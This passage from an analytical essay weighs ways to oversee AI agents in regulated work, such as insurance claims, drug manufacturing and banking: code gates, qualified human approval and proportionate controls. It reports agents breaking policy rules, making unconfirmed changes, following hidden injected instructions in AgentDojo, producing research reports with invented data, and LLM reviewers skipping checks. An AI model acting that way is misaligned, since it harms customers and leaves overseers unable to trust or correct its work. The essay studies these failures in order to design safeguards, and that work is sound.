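Yu and colleagues did find violations for a gate to block at the same retailer, because they also counted changes that the agent made without the customer's confirmation. With a mid-sized open model, the share of executed changes that broke the policy fell from 30.8% without the gate to 6.9% with it at the retailer, and from 66.3% to 2.6% at the airline. They scored both agents with a separate set of hand-written rules, so their result is more informative than the zero violations that Hong and colleagues report with their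 gates, a result guaranteed by construction. The airline figure depends partly on how strictly one reads the policy. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the rate without the gate was 36.8%, which still leaves a large improvement.

The airline agent also made far fewer changes with the gate in place, 116 instead of 353. An agent can avoid breaking rules by doing nothing, so it matters whether customers still got what they needed. Airline task success rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, though a difference of that size could be chance, and retail success barely changed. Hong and colleagues, too, found no loss of task success in any of their three simulated settings.

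*VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed checks on 16 folders of code, logs and reports produced by AI research agents, seven of them defective. The checking code looked for numbers in a report that did not appear in the logs, and for suspicious patterns in the programs, such as invented data. It blocked five of the seven defective folders (71.4%) and two of the nine sound ones. The researchers had these same folders in view when they finished writing the checks, so 71.4% is probably optimistic. One of the five defective folders was blocked by luck. Its report contained a wrong total, but the code flagged some figures in converted units instead, and still flagged them after the researchers corrected the total.

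The two defects that the code missed were a program that divided by the wrong sample size and a conclusion that went beyond the data. In both cases the numbers in the report matched the logs. Yang and colleagues then tried the checks on 18 new reports and got two false alarms. All 18 reports turned out to be sound, so the test could not measure how often the checks miss defects in new work. Research is not a regulated process, so the percentages are weak evidence about insurance claims. The kind of defect the code missed is more relevant, because a claims agent that misreads an exclusion also produces figures that match the records.

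### The cost of a strict rule

A gate can block an agent's wrong action without leading it to the correct one. In one airline task, the gate repeatedly blocked GPT-4o mini, which failed all five attempts. A limit on rejections, after which the case goes to staff, would at least end the loop.

Rules that stop attacks can also stop ordinary work. Yu and colleagues tested their gate on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which documents and messages contain hidden instructions to the agent. In the banking tasks, attackers reached their goal in 46.5% of runs without the gate and in none with it. The key rule let the agent pay only people the user had named or the account had paid before. However, the gate also refused a legitimate request to pay a bill, because the account number appeared only in the bill. The trade-off was much worse in a simulated chat workspace, where one repaired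 rule cut successful attacks from 15 of 105 to none but also cut the completion of ordinary tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%.

An insurer faces the same choice before it pays a garage for the first time. The bank details are in the invoice, where a fraudster would put false ones. The claims gate sends these payments to staff. Whether this is practical depends on how many new garages there are.

Gates also miss violations that their rules don't cover. Of the 40 violations that remained at the retailer, 21 broke two clauses of the policy for which the gate had no rule. A firm can fix omissions like these once it finds them, but duties that nobody knows how to write as code are harder to deal with.

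### Duties that code cannot decide

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, has its content fixed before anyone acts, while a standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", gets its content when someone judges the conduct afterwards. Rhodes, who takes the distinction from the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, illustrates both with a requirement that a firm disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Checking the deadline takes only arithmetic on two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" requires judgement.

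Estimates of how many rules code can enforce vary with the kind of text. Hong and colleagues judged that code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%) in policies for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records agent. Nearly all of the 93 needed only simple checks. The other 33 concerned the agent's manner, not inventing information, following a procedure in order, and common sense. But they chose the airline and car policies because these state verifiable rules, which few of the 80 benchmarks they reviewed do, and an LLM wrote the medical policy. Code appears able to enforce a smaller share of regulators' rules. For Rhodes's study, a person sorted 53 rules from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, and found only 20 that a fixed procedure could settle.

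A firm can sometimes replace a standard with a rule that approximates it. Hong and colleagues discuss an instruction not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code could block compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation", but a customer who asks for "something for my trouble" would then get nothing. An insurer that must pay "reasonable" repair costs could hold any invoice more than 20% above the local average. It would then delay some fair invoices and pay for some unnecessary repairs at ordinary prices, so it might fail in its duty even if it followed its rule perfectly.

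Sorting duties into these two kinds is tedious, so a firm might use an LLM to do it. Rhodes tested whether that is safe by asking four models whether a fixed check could settle each of 832 separate conditions. The conditions came from six collections, including the EU's AI Act, FINRA's guidance and the rules for a working credit agent. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, but of the 231 conditions from regulation, GPT-4o classified 41 as checkable and Llama 3.1 classified 145.

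GPT-4o was more cautious than Llama on the regulatory text but less cautious on the credit agent's 73 conditions, where it called 62 checkable and Llama called 48. It wrongly classed as checkable 71% of the credit agent's conditions that needed judgement, compared with 1% on the regulatory text. Rhodes thinks the wording misled the models. A condition that mentions a field called "customer_consent_logged" looks like a simple lookup, but the agent fills in that field itself, and whether the customer consented is a matter of interpretation.

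A model makes a much more serious mistake when it sends a judgement to code than when it sends a checkable condition to a reviewer. The unnecessary review wastes a little of the firm's money, but the code will record compliance that nobody has assessed, and the result will look like any other pass.

Asking several models and keeping only unanimous answers doesn't solve the problem. In the regulatory text, 97% of the conditions that all four models called checkable really were. In the credit agent's rules, where the models made the same mistakes, only 83% were. Rhodes then had a model write a check for each condition. He rejected checks that read fields the agent could write, ignored changes in the facts or changed their result when the record was reworded. His tests let through 20 of the 73 conditions, three of them wrongly, so the method is not good enough to run unattended.

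The evidence has weaknesses. An LLM supplied the answers treated as correct for the regulatory text, only 24 of the credit agent's conditions needed judgement, and all four models are well behind the best models of late 2026. A small model trained to reason before answering did even worse on the credit rules, but that result is weak evidence of how the strongest models would do.

Rhodes argues that models make this decision constantly, because they face it for every condition of every rule each time they act. For an agent with a narrow job, that seems avoidable. Rhodes himself says that whether a condition is checkable depends on the condition and not on the case, so an insurer's staff can sort the conditions for car claims once and revisit them when the policy wording changes. Hong and colleagues sorted theirs by hand. Sorting would be much harder for an agent that has to apply thousands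 of regulations its owner has never read through.

### Who decides that a person is needed

An obvious way to pick out the cases that need judgement is to let the agent do it, since it has just read the file. Pacella and colleagues tested this on a contact-centre company's process for setting up new employees' computer accounts. A model chose one of three routes for each employee: standard, enhanced or human approval. Company policy required human approval for 43 of the 166 employees because they had both access to sensitive data and a managerial or contractor role.

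Qwen2.5, a small open model, sent none of the 43 employees who needed human approval to a person. It chose the enhanced route every time, one step below human approval, so it had detected a risk. Its overall accuracy was still 74% because most employees didn't need approval. Llama 3.1, which is about the same size, sent all 43 to a person, along with ten employees who didn't need approval.

The remedy was a minimum set in code. The program works out the least strict route that the policy allows and compares it with the model's choice:

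final route = the stricter of (model's choice, policy minimum)

After that, neither model could miss a mandatory approval. This follows from the formula and needed no experiment, as Pacella and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment does show that the models failed without the formula, but the employee records were synthetic, the models were small, and Pacella and colleagues had deliberately kept the policy out of the instructions. A strong model given the rule would surely do better. Still, there is no reason to expect it to be perfect, given how often GPT-5 broke airline rules that were in its instructions, and three lines of code are enough to prevent missed approvals here.

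The minimum can make a decision stricter but never more lenient, so it did not stop Llama from sending eight employees to a person unnecessarily. This restriction mostly suits an insurer, and it allows a safe use of self-review. In the claims gate, the agent can refer any claim it finds doubtful to staff, but it can't override the £5,000 limit. If its doubts are mistaken, the insurer loses some staff time.

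The arrangement still fails when the agent is wrong but has no doubts. In the earlier case of the customer delivering takeaway meals, the agent is confident that the "hire or reward" exclusion covers only taxis, so it doesn't ask for staff. The gate approves the payment because the policy was in force, the payee is a known garage, and £1,900 matches the amount implied by the invoice and the customer's share. To stop this payment, the insurer could add a question about paid work to the claim form and send every "yes" to a claims handler, who would have to decide what the exclusion means.

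## The case for approval by a qualified person

Someone who knows insurance should decide whether a takeaway delivery counts as driving "for hire or reward". Advocates of human approval would apply the same principle to all of an agent's important work. A named person with the right qualifications would read the work, and it would take effect only if that person approved it.

A second model or a program might qualify as an independent reviewer, but neither can hold a professional licence, answer an inspector's questions or lose a job. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, finds three arguments for human oversight in the academic literature: people can catch bias and error, they can answer for decisions where an AI system has no legal liability, and they bring empathy and a sense of context.

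Naming the employee who approves a refusal is useful even though the insurer is liable for a wrongly refused claim with or without that approval. The named person has a reason to read the file closely and can explain the decision later. If nobody is named, each department can assume that another one checked.

The claims handler can phone the customer to ask who paid for the delivery, and she may remember that the insurer lost a dispute over the same exclusion last year. An agent could use both facts, but only if someone had thought to give it access to them.

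The qualified person also needs the power to refuse approval. She has that power formally but not in practice if her manager asks her to justify every refusal but never an approval, and she has to clear her queue by five o'clock.

### The Purolea case

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan, had nobody qualified to review what its AI produced. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected its factory in October 2025. According to the FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2 April 2026), the firm told investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. It had used AI to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records.

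The FDA's letter to Purolea allows a firm to use AI to help write documents if the firm reviews the documents for accuracy and compliance. Purolea had not done so, and the FDA cited this as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c). That regulation, which is much older than LLMs, makes a drug maker's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications.

Investigators also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without process validation, the use of evidence to establish that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. The owner replied that she had not known the law required it, because the AI agent's output had not mentioned it.

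The owner had full authority to reject anything the agent wrote, but she didn't know enough to notice that something was missing. A careful reader with no training might find two numbers in a procedure that contradict each other, but only someone who knows the rules will notice that a requirement is missing. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed by Eglovitch (2026) in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, reads the letter in much the same way. In her view, the trouble was that nobody at the firm knew enough to recognise wrong advice. She doesn't think the FDA objects to drafting with AI.

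Purolea has stopped making drugs. If it resumes and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. The FDA addressed this condition to one firm but derived it from rules that bind every drug maker, so others would be wise to follow it.

The AI finding was a small part of the letter. Investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in the building. The firm had not tested its products for harmful microbes, had relied on suppliers' certificates without establishing that they were reliable, and was selling unapproved drugs for shingles and genital herpes. The FDA would probably have sent a warning letter without the AI finding, so we can't infer from this case how it would treat a clean, well-run factory whose only fault was a set of unreviewed documents. It's also unclear how agentic Purolea's tool was.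 Richardson guesses that it was off-the-shelf, and a chatbot could have done everything the letter describes.

### Two European rules

European regulators have considered going further than the FDA. Medicine makers in the EU follow guidance on good manufacturing practice (GMP), and a planned addition, Annex 22, will cover AI. The 2025 draft of *Annex 22*, posted on the site of PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, advised manufacturers not to use LLMs in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It gave the same advice about any model that might return different outputs for identical inputs. For less critical work it allowed LLMs, with qualified and trained staff always responsible for making sure that the output was suitable.

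The draft poses a problem for advocates of human approval because it accepts a qualified reviewer as a safeguard only where a mistake would not directly affect patients or products. It keeps LLMs out of critical work altogether, and there would be little reason to do so if reviewers were trusted to catch an LLM's mistakes.

The exclusion may not remain in the final rule. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) counted about 1,300 comments on the draft, and Paris (2026) reports in *European GMP Regulations* that many stakeholders opposed a categorical ban on particular technologies. EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Its announcement, *Good manufacturing practice*, lists questions that include how much human oversight a manufacturer still needs once it has guardrails, and whether no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough for some critical decisions. EMA's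 *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 as the planned publication date for the final rule.

The EU's AI Act covers many more industries but requires less. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the provision on human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output.

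Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output. It comes close only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. In that case, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. The article also covers only awareness of automation bias and does not require anyone to measure whether overseers resist it.

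These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The Annex III uses include credit assessment and originally had a deadline of 2 August 2026, as National Law Review explains.

### Utah's pilot of AI prescribing

Approval can also be a temporary stage. In autumn 2026 Utah allowed an AI system from the company Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments to adults without an office visit. Reporting for Becker's Hospital Review, Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Up to the 500th patient, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards.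 From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample. (Bank supervisors would describe this as a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop.)

The state has kept the possible harm small. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, it doesn't handle severe acne, and the pilot ends on 5 October 2027. Reviews in the second stage are daily, so a patient might use an unsuitable cream for a day or so before a physician notices.

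Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. They may have disagreed with up to 4%, and from the second stage onwards such prescriptions reach patients before a physician sees them. A disagreement about acne cream isn't necessarily a mistake, and even a mistake may not harm the patient. But if the clinicians saw the recommendation before forming their own view, the 96% probably overstates how often they would have chosen the same treatment. One hundred approved prescriptions would also provide little evidence about rare errors.

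Qualified people don't always decide whether such arrangements go ahead. Since January 2026, another company, Doctronic, has used AI in Utah to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that physicians verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then a random sample of about 10%. In April, the state's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter making this recommendation, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Utah has since approved further pilots, including Nolla's.

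These pilots also leave open who is responsible when nobody approved the prescription. Michelle Mello, a professor interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, says the courts have not settled questions of liability, mostly because nobody has asked them to. She considers most of the drugs in Doctronic's pilot low-risk, but warns that a narrow permission for AI can quickly become much wider.

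### How well people catch an AI's errors

Approval protects patients and customers only if the reviewer notices the errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on automation bias, which distinguishes between following wrong advice and missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Purolea's owner made the second mistake when she left out process validation.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on wrong advice. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

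| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists misread most of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. If claims handlers corrected the same share of an agent's errors, the insurer with 200 wrong payments a month would still send out 109 of them with very experienced handlers and 160 with inexperienced ones. Reviewing claims is different from reading mammograms, so these figures only give a sense of scale. The suggestions in the experiment were also wrong much more often than the insurer's agent is, which if anything should have made the radiologists more suspicious than a handler would be.

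A newer experiment gives a lower figure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in front of them. In 38 of 560 cases (7%), wrong advice overturned the expert's correct initial judgement. But the 560 cases include all those where the advice was good or the expert had already been wrong, so experts accepted more than 7% of the bad advice that could have misled them. Overall, the AI still made them more accurate.

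Rosbach and colleagues also set a time limit for half of the images. Under time pressure, the experts did not abandon correct judgements more often, but they relied more on the AI and their resulting errors were larger. This should concern insurers too, since a hurried handler might approve an overpayment of £2,000 instead of one of £200.

Both experiments tested people on images, and neither involved an LLM agent, but the pattern extends to other clinical decisions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which people were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no AI advice.

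A more reliable agent may make its reviewer less careful. A handler who approves 300 payments a day sees about six wrong ones if the agent errs 2% of the time. If a better model cuts the rate to 0.2%, she sees about three in a five-day week and has good reason to expect the next payment to be fine. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested the effect of such expectations on LLM reviewers. When the instructions put the drafter's error rate at 3% although it was 30%, 29 of 40 reviews involved no lookup, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. When the instructions gave the true rate, every review included a lookup and no wrong figure reached the client. This is only indirect evidence about people, but it fits the radiologists' behaviour after ten correct suggestions.

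### Making approval harder to give carelessly

Advocates of human approval can reply that a firm should design the review around these weaknesses. One method is to plant errors in the handler's queue. If software adds one wrong payment for every 50 real ones, she sees about 12 errors a day instead of six, and the insurer learns what share she catches. The software removes the planted payments before any money moves. The planted errors should be copies of the agent's own past mistakes rather than simple typing errors.

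The draft of Annex 22 applies a similar idea to the simpler models it does allow in critical work. If a manufacturer tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, it should monitor that person's training and performance as it would for any other manual process.

Firms can learn from refusals even without planting errors. DLA Piper recommends that firms record and analyse cases where a person overrides the system. A handler who sees six wrong payments a day and catches 70% of them should refuse about four a day, so a week without refusals is a warning sign.

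Giving the handler fewer payments also helps, since 300 in an eight-hour day leaves only 96 seconds for each. Rosbach and colleagues' results suggest that more time would make her errors smaller but not much rarer, so a limit on volume works best alongside other measures.

A more promising change is to show her the evidence before the recommendation. She would see the policy, the invoice and the customer's answers, and enter her own decision on the exclusion and the amount. The screen would show the agent's £1,900 only after that, and a disagreement would go to a colleague. Asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. But she would do most of the work herself, so the agent would save the insurer little on those claims.

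Showing the evidence next to the recommendation takes less effort, and it can work well where the evidence is easy to check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that cites the relevant documents in debt cases where the court may rule by default. Reviewers with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those without it, and 24% to 34% faster. They made 62% fewer errors on the balance of the debt, which a reviewer can look up in the cited document. The meaning of "hire or reward" is harder to look up. A handler who sees the clause beside the agent's confident reading may accept that reading, so it is safer to have her decide questions of interpretation before she sees it.

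Careful review takes time even when an agent writes the draft. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* describes a pilot trial at Kyoto University Hospital in which 17 physicians wrote discharge summaries for simulated patients, either from scratch or by correcting an LLM's draft. Those with a draft finished about a minute sooner on average, but the confidence interval ran from two and a half minutes faster to half a minute slower.

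The insurer's cost depends mostly on how long a handler spends on each payment. Approving all 10,000 payments at 96 seconds each takes 267 hours a month, the work of fewer than two full-time employees. At ten minutes each, it takes 1,667 hours, the work of about ten. An insurer that can't spare ten people has to decide which payments most need a full reading.

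## The case for controls in proportion to consequences

Advocates of proportionate controls think the insurer should choose checks according to what would happen if a payment were wrong. In their view, a claims handler should read any decision that could ruin a customer, ordinary code should test whatever it can, and an agent's review of its own work may be enough where mistakes are small and easy to fix.

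### What a check is worth

The argument is mostly arithmetic. For each payment:

expected saving from a check = error rate × average cost of an error × share of errors caught

Suppose a handler costs £30 an hour, so a ten-minute check costs £5. She catches 70% of errors, the agent gets 2% of payments wrong, and a typical error on a small claim costs £40. On average, each check then saves the insurer 56p, for a net loss of £4.44. The check pays for itself only if a typical error costs more than about £357.

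A self-review that costs 2p and catches 40% of the same errors saves 32p. It catches fewer errors than the handler does but is much better value. Adding her reading after a self-review makes even less sense, because fewer errors are left to find. If she still catches 70% of them, the break-even point rises to about £595. These figures are invented, but moderate changes to them wouldn't make it worth spending £5 to look for a £40 error.

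Requiring a person to review every case also takes time away from the cases that most need review. In the previous section, the handlers had 96 seconds for each of 10,000 payments. If they read only the 500 payments with the most serious consequences, they would have 32 minutes for each payment in the same total time.

An error is reversible in practice only if somebody notices it. A customer who receives £40 too little may complain, but one who receives £40 too much probably won't. Some small errors, such as a £200 payment to a fraudster's account, can't be reversed at all. The insurer therefore has to assess size and reversibility separately.

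### The US guidance on model risk

US bank supervisors have long asked banks to match their scrutiny of a model to its importance. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had relied on models that underestimated how far losses would coincide in a crisis, and too few independent people had challenged those models.

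On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Under SR 26-2, the amount of oversight depends on a model's materiality, which combines its exposure (how much business its output affects) with its purpose. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may need only to identify the model, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

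SR 26-2 keeps a central idea of the 2011 guidance, "effective challenge", and defines it as "critical analysis conducted by objective experts" who assess a model's risk and bring about changes. These experts need three things:

- the expertise to criticise the model;
- enough independence to stay objective;
- the standing and influence to get changes made.

An agent that reviews its own work has no independence from that work and no standing in the organisation, so it can't provide effective challenge. But effective challenge applies to a model over its whole life, and a bank doesn't have to repeat it for every output. Experts could challenge the agent and its self-review together, measure how many errors remain after self-review, and then rely on self-review alone for minor cases. This is probably the most defensible version of the argument for proportionality, because independent people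 have tested the check even though they don't read every output.

The three agencies also state that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure". SR 11-7 had put more weight on separation, advising that people with no responsibility for developing or using the model should generally do the validation. Advocates of proportionality can cite the new wording to support judging a check by what it catches. But effective challenge still requires enough independence to keep the experts objective. A bank could reasonably conclude that it doesn't need a separate validation department, but not that developers may approve their own models.

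The agencies say they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with SR 26-2, but they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to determine suitable controls through its own risk management and governance. SR 26-2 also leaves deterministic, rule-based software out of its definition of a model. If a bank used an agent behind a fixed-rule gate like the one described earlier, SR 26-2 would cover neither the agent nor the gate, and its principles could apply only by analogy.

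The agencies planned to gather views on this gap. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, they promised a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including agents. It had not appeared by early December, more than seven months later.

Tolomia (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now discuss AI in every routine examination, mainly to gather facts. One question is whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*).

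### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework that covers agents, Bulletin 2026-54 (*Super Intelligence*, 2026). A recent executive order uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the framework isn't limited to systems more capable than a bank's staff.

The OCC's overarching principle is that a bank's controls could become more intensive as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. A bank may classify each use by those consequences, by the degree of human oversight and by "transfer of agency" (roughly, how much the bank lets the system act on its own). These factors matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

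The framework groups sixteen components under six pillars. Two components appear under two pillars each. The last column lists questions an examiner might use to apply the pillars to a claims agent.

| Pillar | Components | Possible question |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | May the agent refuse a claim, or only propose payments? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What happens to the customer if it is wrong? |
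| Control | Cybersecurity; privacy; compliance; data governance; model risk management; human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls | What prevents a payment to the wrong account? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Who is accountable for the agent? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Can staff switch it off and still pay claims? |
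| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | What evidence shows that the checks still work? |

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains the two kinds of human control. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it or the system acts on it. With a human on the loop, a person actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. A handler who receives a list of yesterday's payments is not on the loop for them, because she can no longer stop them. The choice between the two may depend on consequences, autonomy, reversibility and the volume of work.

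Independence can vary in the same way. According to Morrison Foerster, the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may all depend on how material the use is. The OCC also lets banks adapt the independence of their model risk work to the consequences, how fast the system changes and how much its answers vary. This is the most useful part of the framework for advocates of proportionality, because it treats independence as a matter of degree. But it doesn't by itself justify letting a model check its own output with nobody else involved.

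Human oversight can be both a reason to put a task in a lower tier and a consequence of putting it in a higher one. An insurer could put refusals of large claims in a low tier because a handler approves each one, and then give the handler two minutes per refusal because they are in a low tier. To avoid this, the insurer should first classify the task as if no checks existed, and then decide which checks it needs.

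The framework is a resource for examiners and sets no expectations for banks. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Many banks will probably assess themselves anyway, because the framework indicates what an examiner may ask.

*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the state regulators' umbrella group published a guide in September 2026 with questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so the guide could reach many small banks that SR 26-2 mostly does not cover. State insurance regulators are at an earlier stage. Minutes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC, 2026) describe a pilot in which 12 states tested a supplement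 for evaluating AI risk. Some states used it in examinations they had already planned, others used it as a separate questionnaire, and each could change the questions.

Guideline E-23, from Canada's financial supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to insurers as well as banks and counts AI and machine-learning methods as models. Firms rate the risk of each model and scale their controls to the rating. The principle is much the same as in SR 26-2, but a Canadian firm can't exclude AI from the guideline on the grounds that it is new.

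### Sorting three tasks of the claims agent

An insurer could sort its agent's work along these lines. The tiers below are an illustration, not the OCC's own.

| | Letter asking for a missing document | Repair payment under £500 | Refusal of a £40,000 claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of an error | Confusion and a few days' delay | A small loss to the insurer or the customer | Possible financial ruin for the customer |
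| Reversibility | A second letter usually fixes it | Good if someone notices, poor if a fraudster has the money | Poor, and it depends on the customer appealing |
| What the agent may do | Write and send the letter | Propose a payment to the gate | Prepare the file and recommend |
| Fixed-rule checks | Address from the customer's record, approved template | The full payment gate | Policy dates, complete documents |
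| Human involvement | Staff read a monthly sample | A handler monitors payments and can stop them; staff redo a sample | A qualified handler decides each case |
| Role of self-review | Enough for the wording | Enough for what code can't test, once staff have measured it | Can add scrutiny but never remove it |

The agent can check its own draft against the list of documents in the file, because if it asks for the wrong photograph, the customer will probably phone and the insurer will apologise. The address matters more because a letter to the wrong person discloses private information, so code should copy the address from the customer's record. The template keeps the letter to its purpose by preventing the agent from adding statements such as "your policy does not cover this accident", which would amount to a refusal.

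For the small payment, the gate checks the amount and the payee, and self-review covers questions that require reading, such as whether an exclusion applies. The agent may misread the "hire or reward" exclusion and then repeat the mistake when it reviews its own work. The insurer can accept that risk for a £300 repair if staff redo enough small claims to notice a repeated misreading. A person should still check any new payee, even for a £50 invoice, because the insurer can't easily reverse a payment to the wrong bank account.

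A human handler needs to review the refusal and, as with other questions of interpretation, should decide before she sees the agent's recommendation. If the insurer refuses 50 large claims a month and each review takes an hour, she needs 50 hours, less than a fifth of the time needed to approve every payment at 96 seconds each. Self-review can still alert her to a doubtful case, but it doesn't justify shortening her review.

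Tasks can also change tier. If the insurer raises the limit for small payments from £500 to £2,000, the agent does the same work but the possible losses are larger, so the insurer should reconsider the checks.

### Firms that choose their own tiers

Critics can object that the firm sorts its own tasks and saves money whenever it puts one in a lower tier. The incentive is worse for refusals. An insurer that wrongly refuses a £40,000 claim keeps £40,000 unless the customer challenges the decision. If it applied the formula above to its own costs alone, it might put refusals in the lowest tier. The formula gives a sensible answer only if "cost of an error" includes the customer's loss.

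A firm can also underestimate a task's consequences by accident. Suppose the agent writes to ask the customer for a document she has already sent. She assumes the letter is a mistake and ignores it, and the insurer's software closes her claim after 30 days without a reply. The insurer has in effect refused her claim because of a lowest-tier letter that no handler read. It could prevent this by treating any closure without payment as a refusal.

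Advocates can reply that a firm can control how it chooses tiers and an auditor can test those choices. Someone outside the claims department could approve each classification against written criteria and record the reasons. An auditor could classify a sample of tasks independently and compare the results. Any unclassified task would go into the highest tier, so if the insurer forgot to classify one, it would pay for extra controls and the customer would not lose protection.

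The reply works best if a supervisor can make the firm correct a bad classification, and US bank examiners have limited means of doing so. SR 26-2 rules out criticism for non-compliance alone, and regulators have made supervisory criticism harder in general. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked them to scrap those recent policies, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The request was about cyber risk, but the same limits could discourage an examiner from objecting when they think a bank has put an agent in too low a tier.

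### Small errors at volume

The second objection is that small errors can add up to a large loss. Suppose the agent misreads a clause and underpays every windscreen claim by £20. With 3,000 claims a month, customers lose £60,000 a month, which is more than a single customer would lose if a £40,000 claim were wrongly refused. No single payment comes near a limit, and few customers will argue over £20. In self-review, the agent would probably misread the clause again.

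An insurer can answer most of this objection by assigning tiers to whole classes of decisions and counting volume among the consequences. It also needs somebody other than the agent to redo a sample of the decisions. Since this error affects every windscreen claim, the first one that a handler recalculates from the policy would reveal it. Fifty readings a month at £5 each cost £250, which is little compared with a £60,000 error. Rare errors are harder to find by sampling, but they do less damage in total if each one is small.

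US guidance does little to encourage banks to assess the combined risk from agents. SR 26-2 treats assessing aggregate model risk as sound practice, including the risk that several models rely on the same assumptions or data, but it excludes agents. The OCC's framework covers agents but explicitly does not require banks to aggregate the risk from them. A firm that uses one model for letters, payments and refusals has a common source of error in all three tiers, and would have to decide for itself to look for that error.

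Errors can also pass from a low tier to a high one. American Banker warns that when several agents share a process, one agent's output becomes the next one's input and bad decisions spread. A single agent can cause the same problem. Suppose it summarises a claim file for the handler and leaves out the customer's statement that nobody paid her for the delivery. The handler may refuse a £40,000 claim because of that summary. Although it looks like harmless internal drafting, the summary therefore belongs in the same tier as the refusal, unless the handler also reads the original file. Morrison Foerster includes interdependencies in its list of factors a bank may consider, which gives an examiner a reason to ask about such cases.

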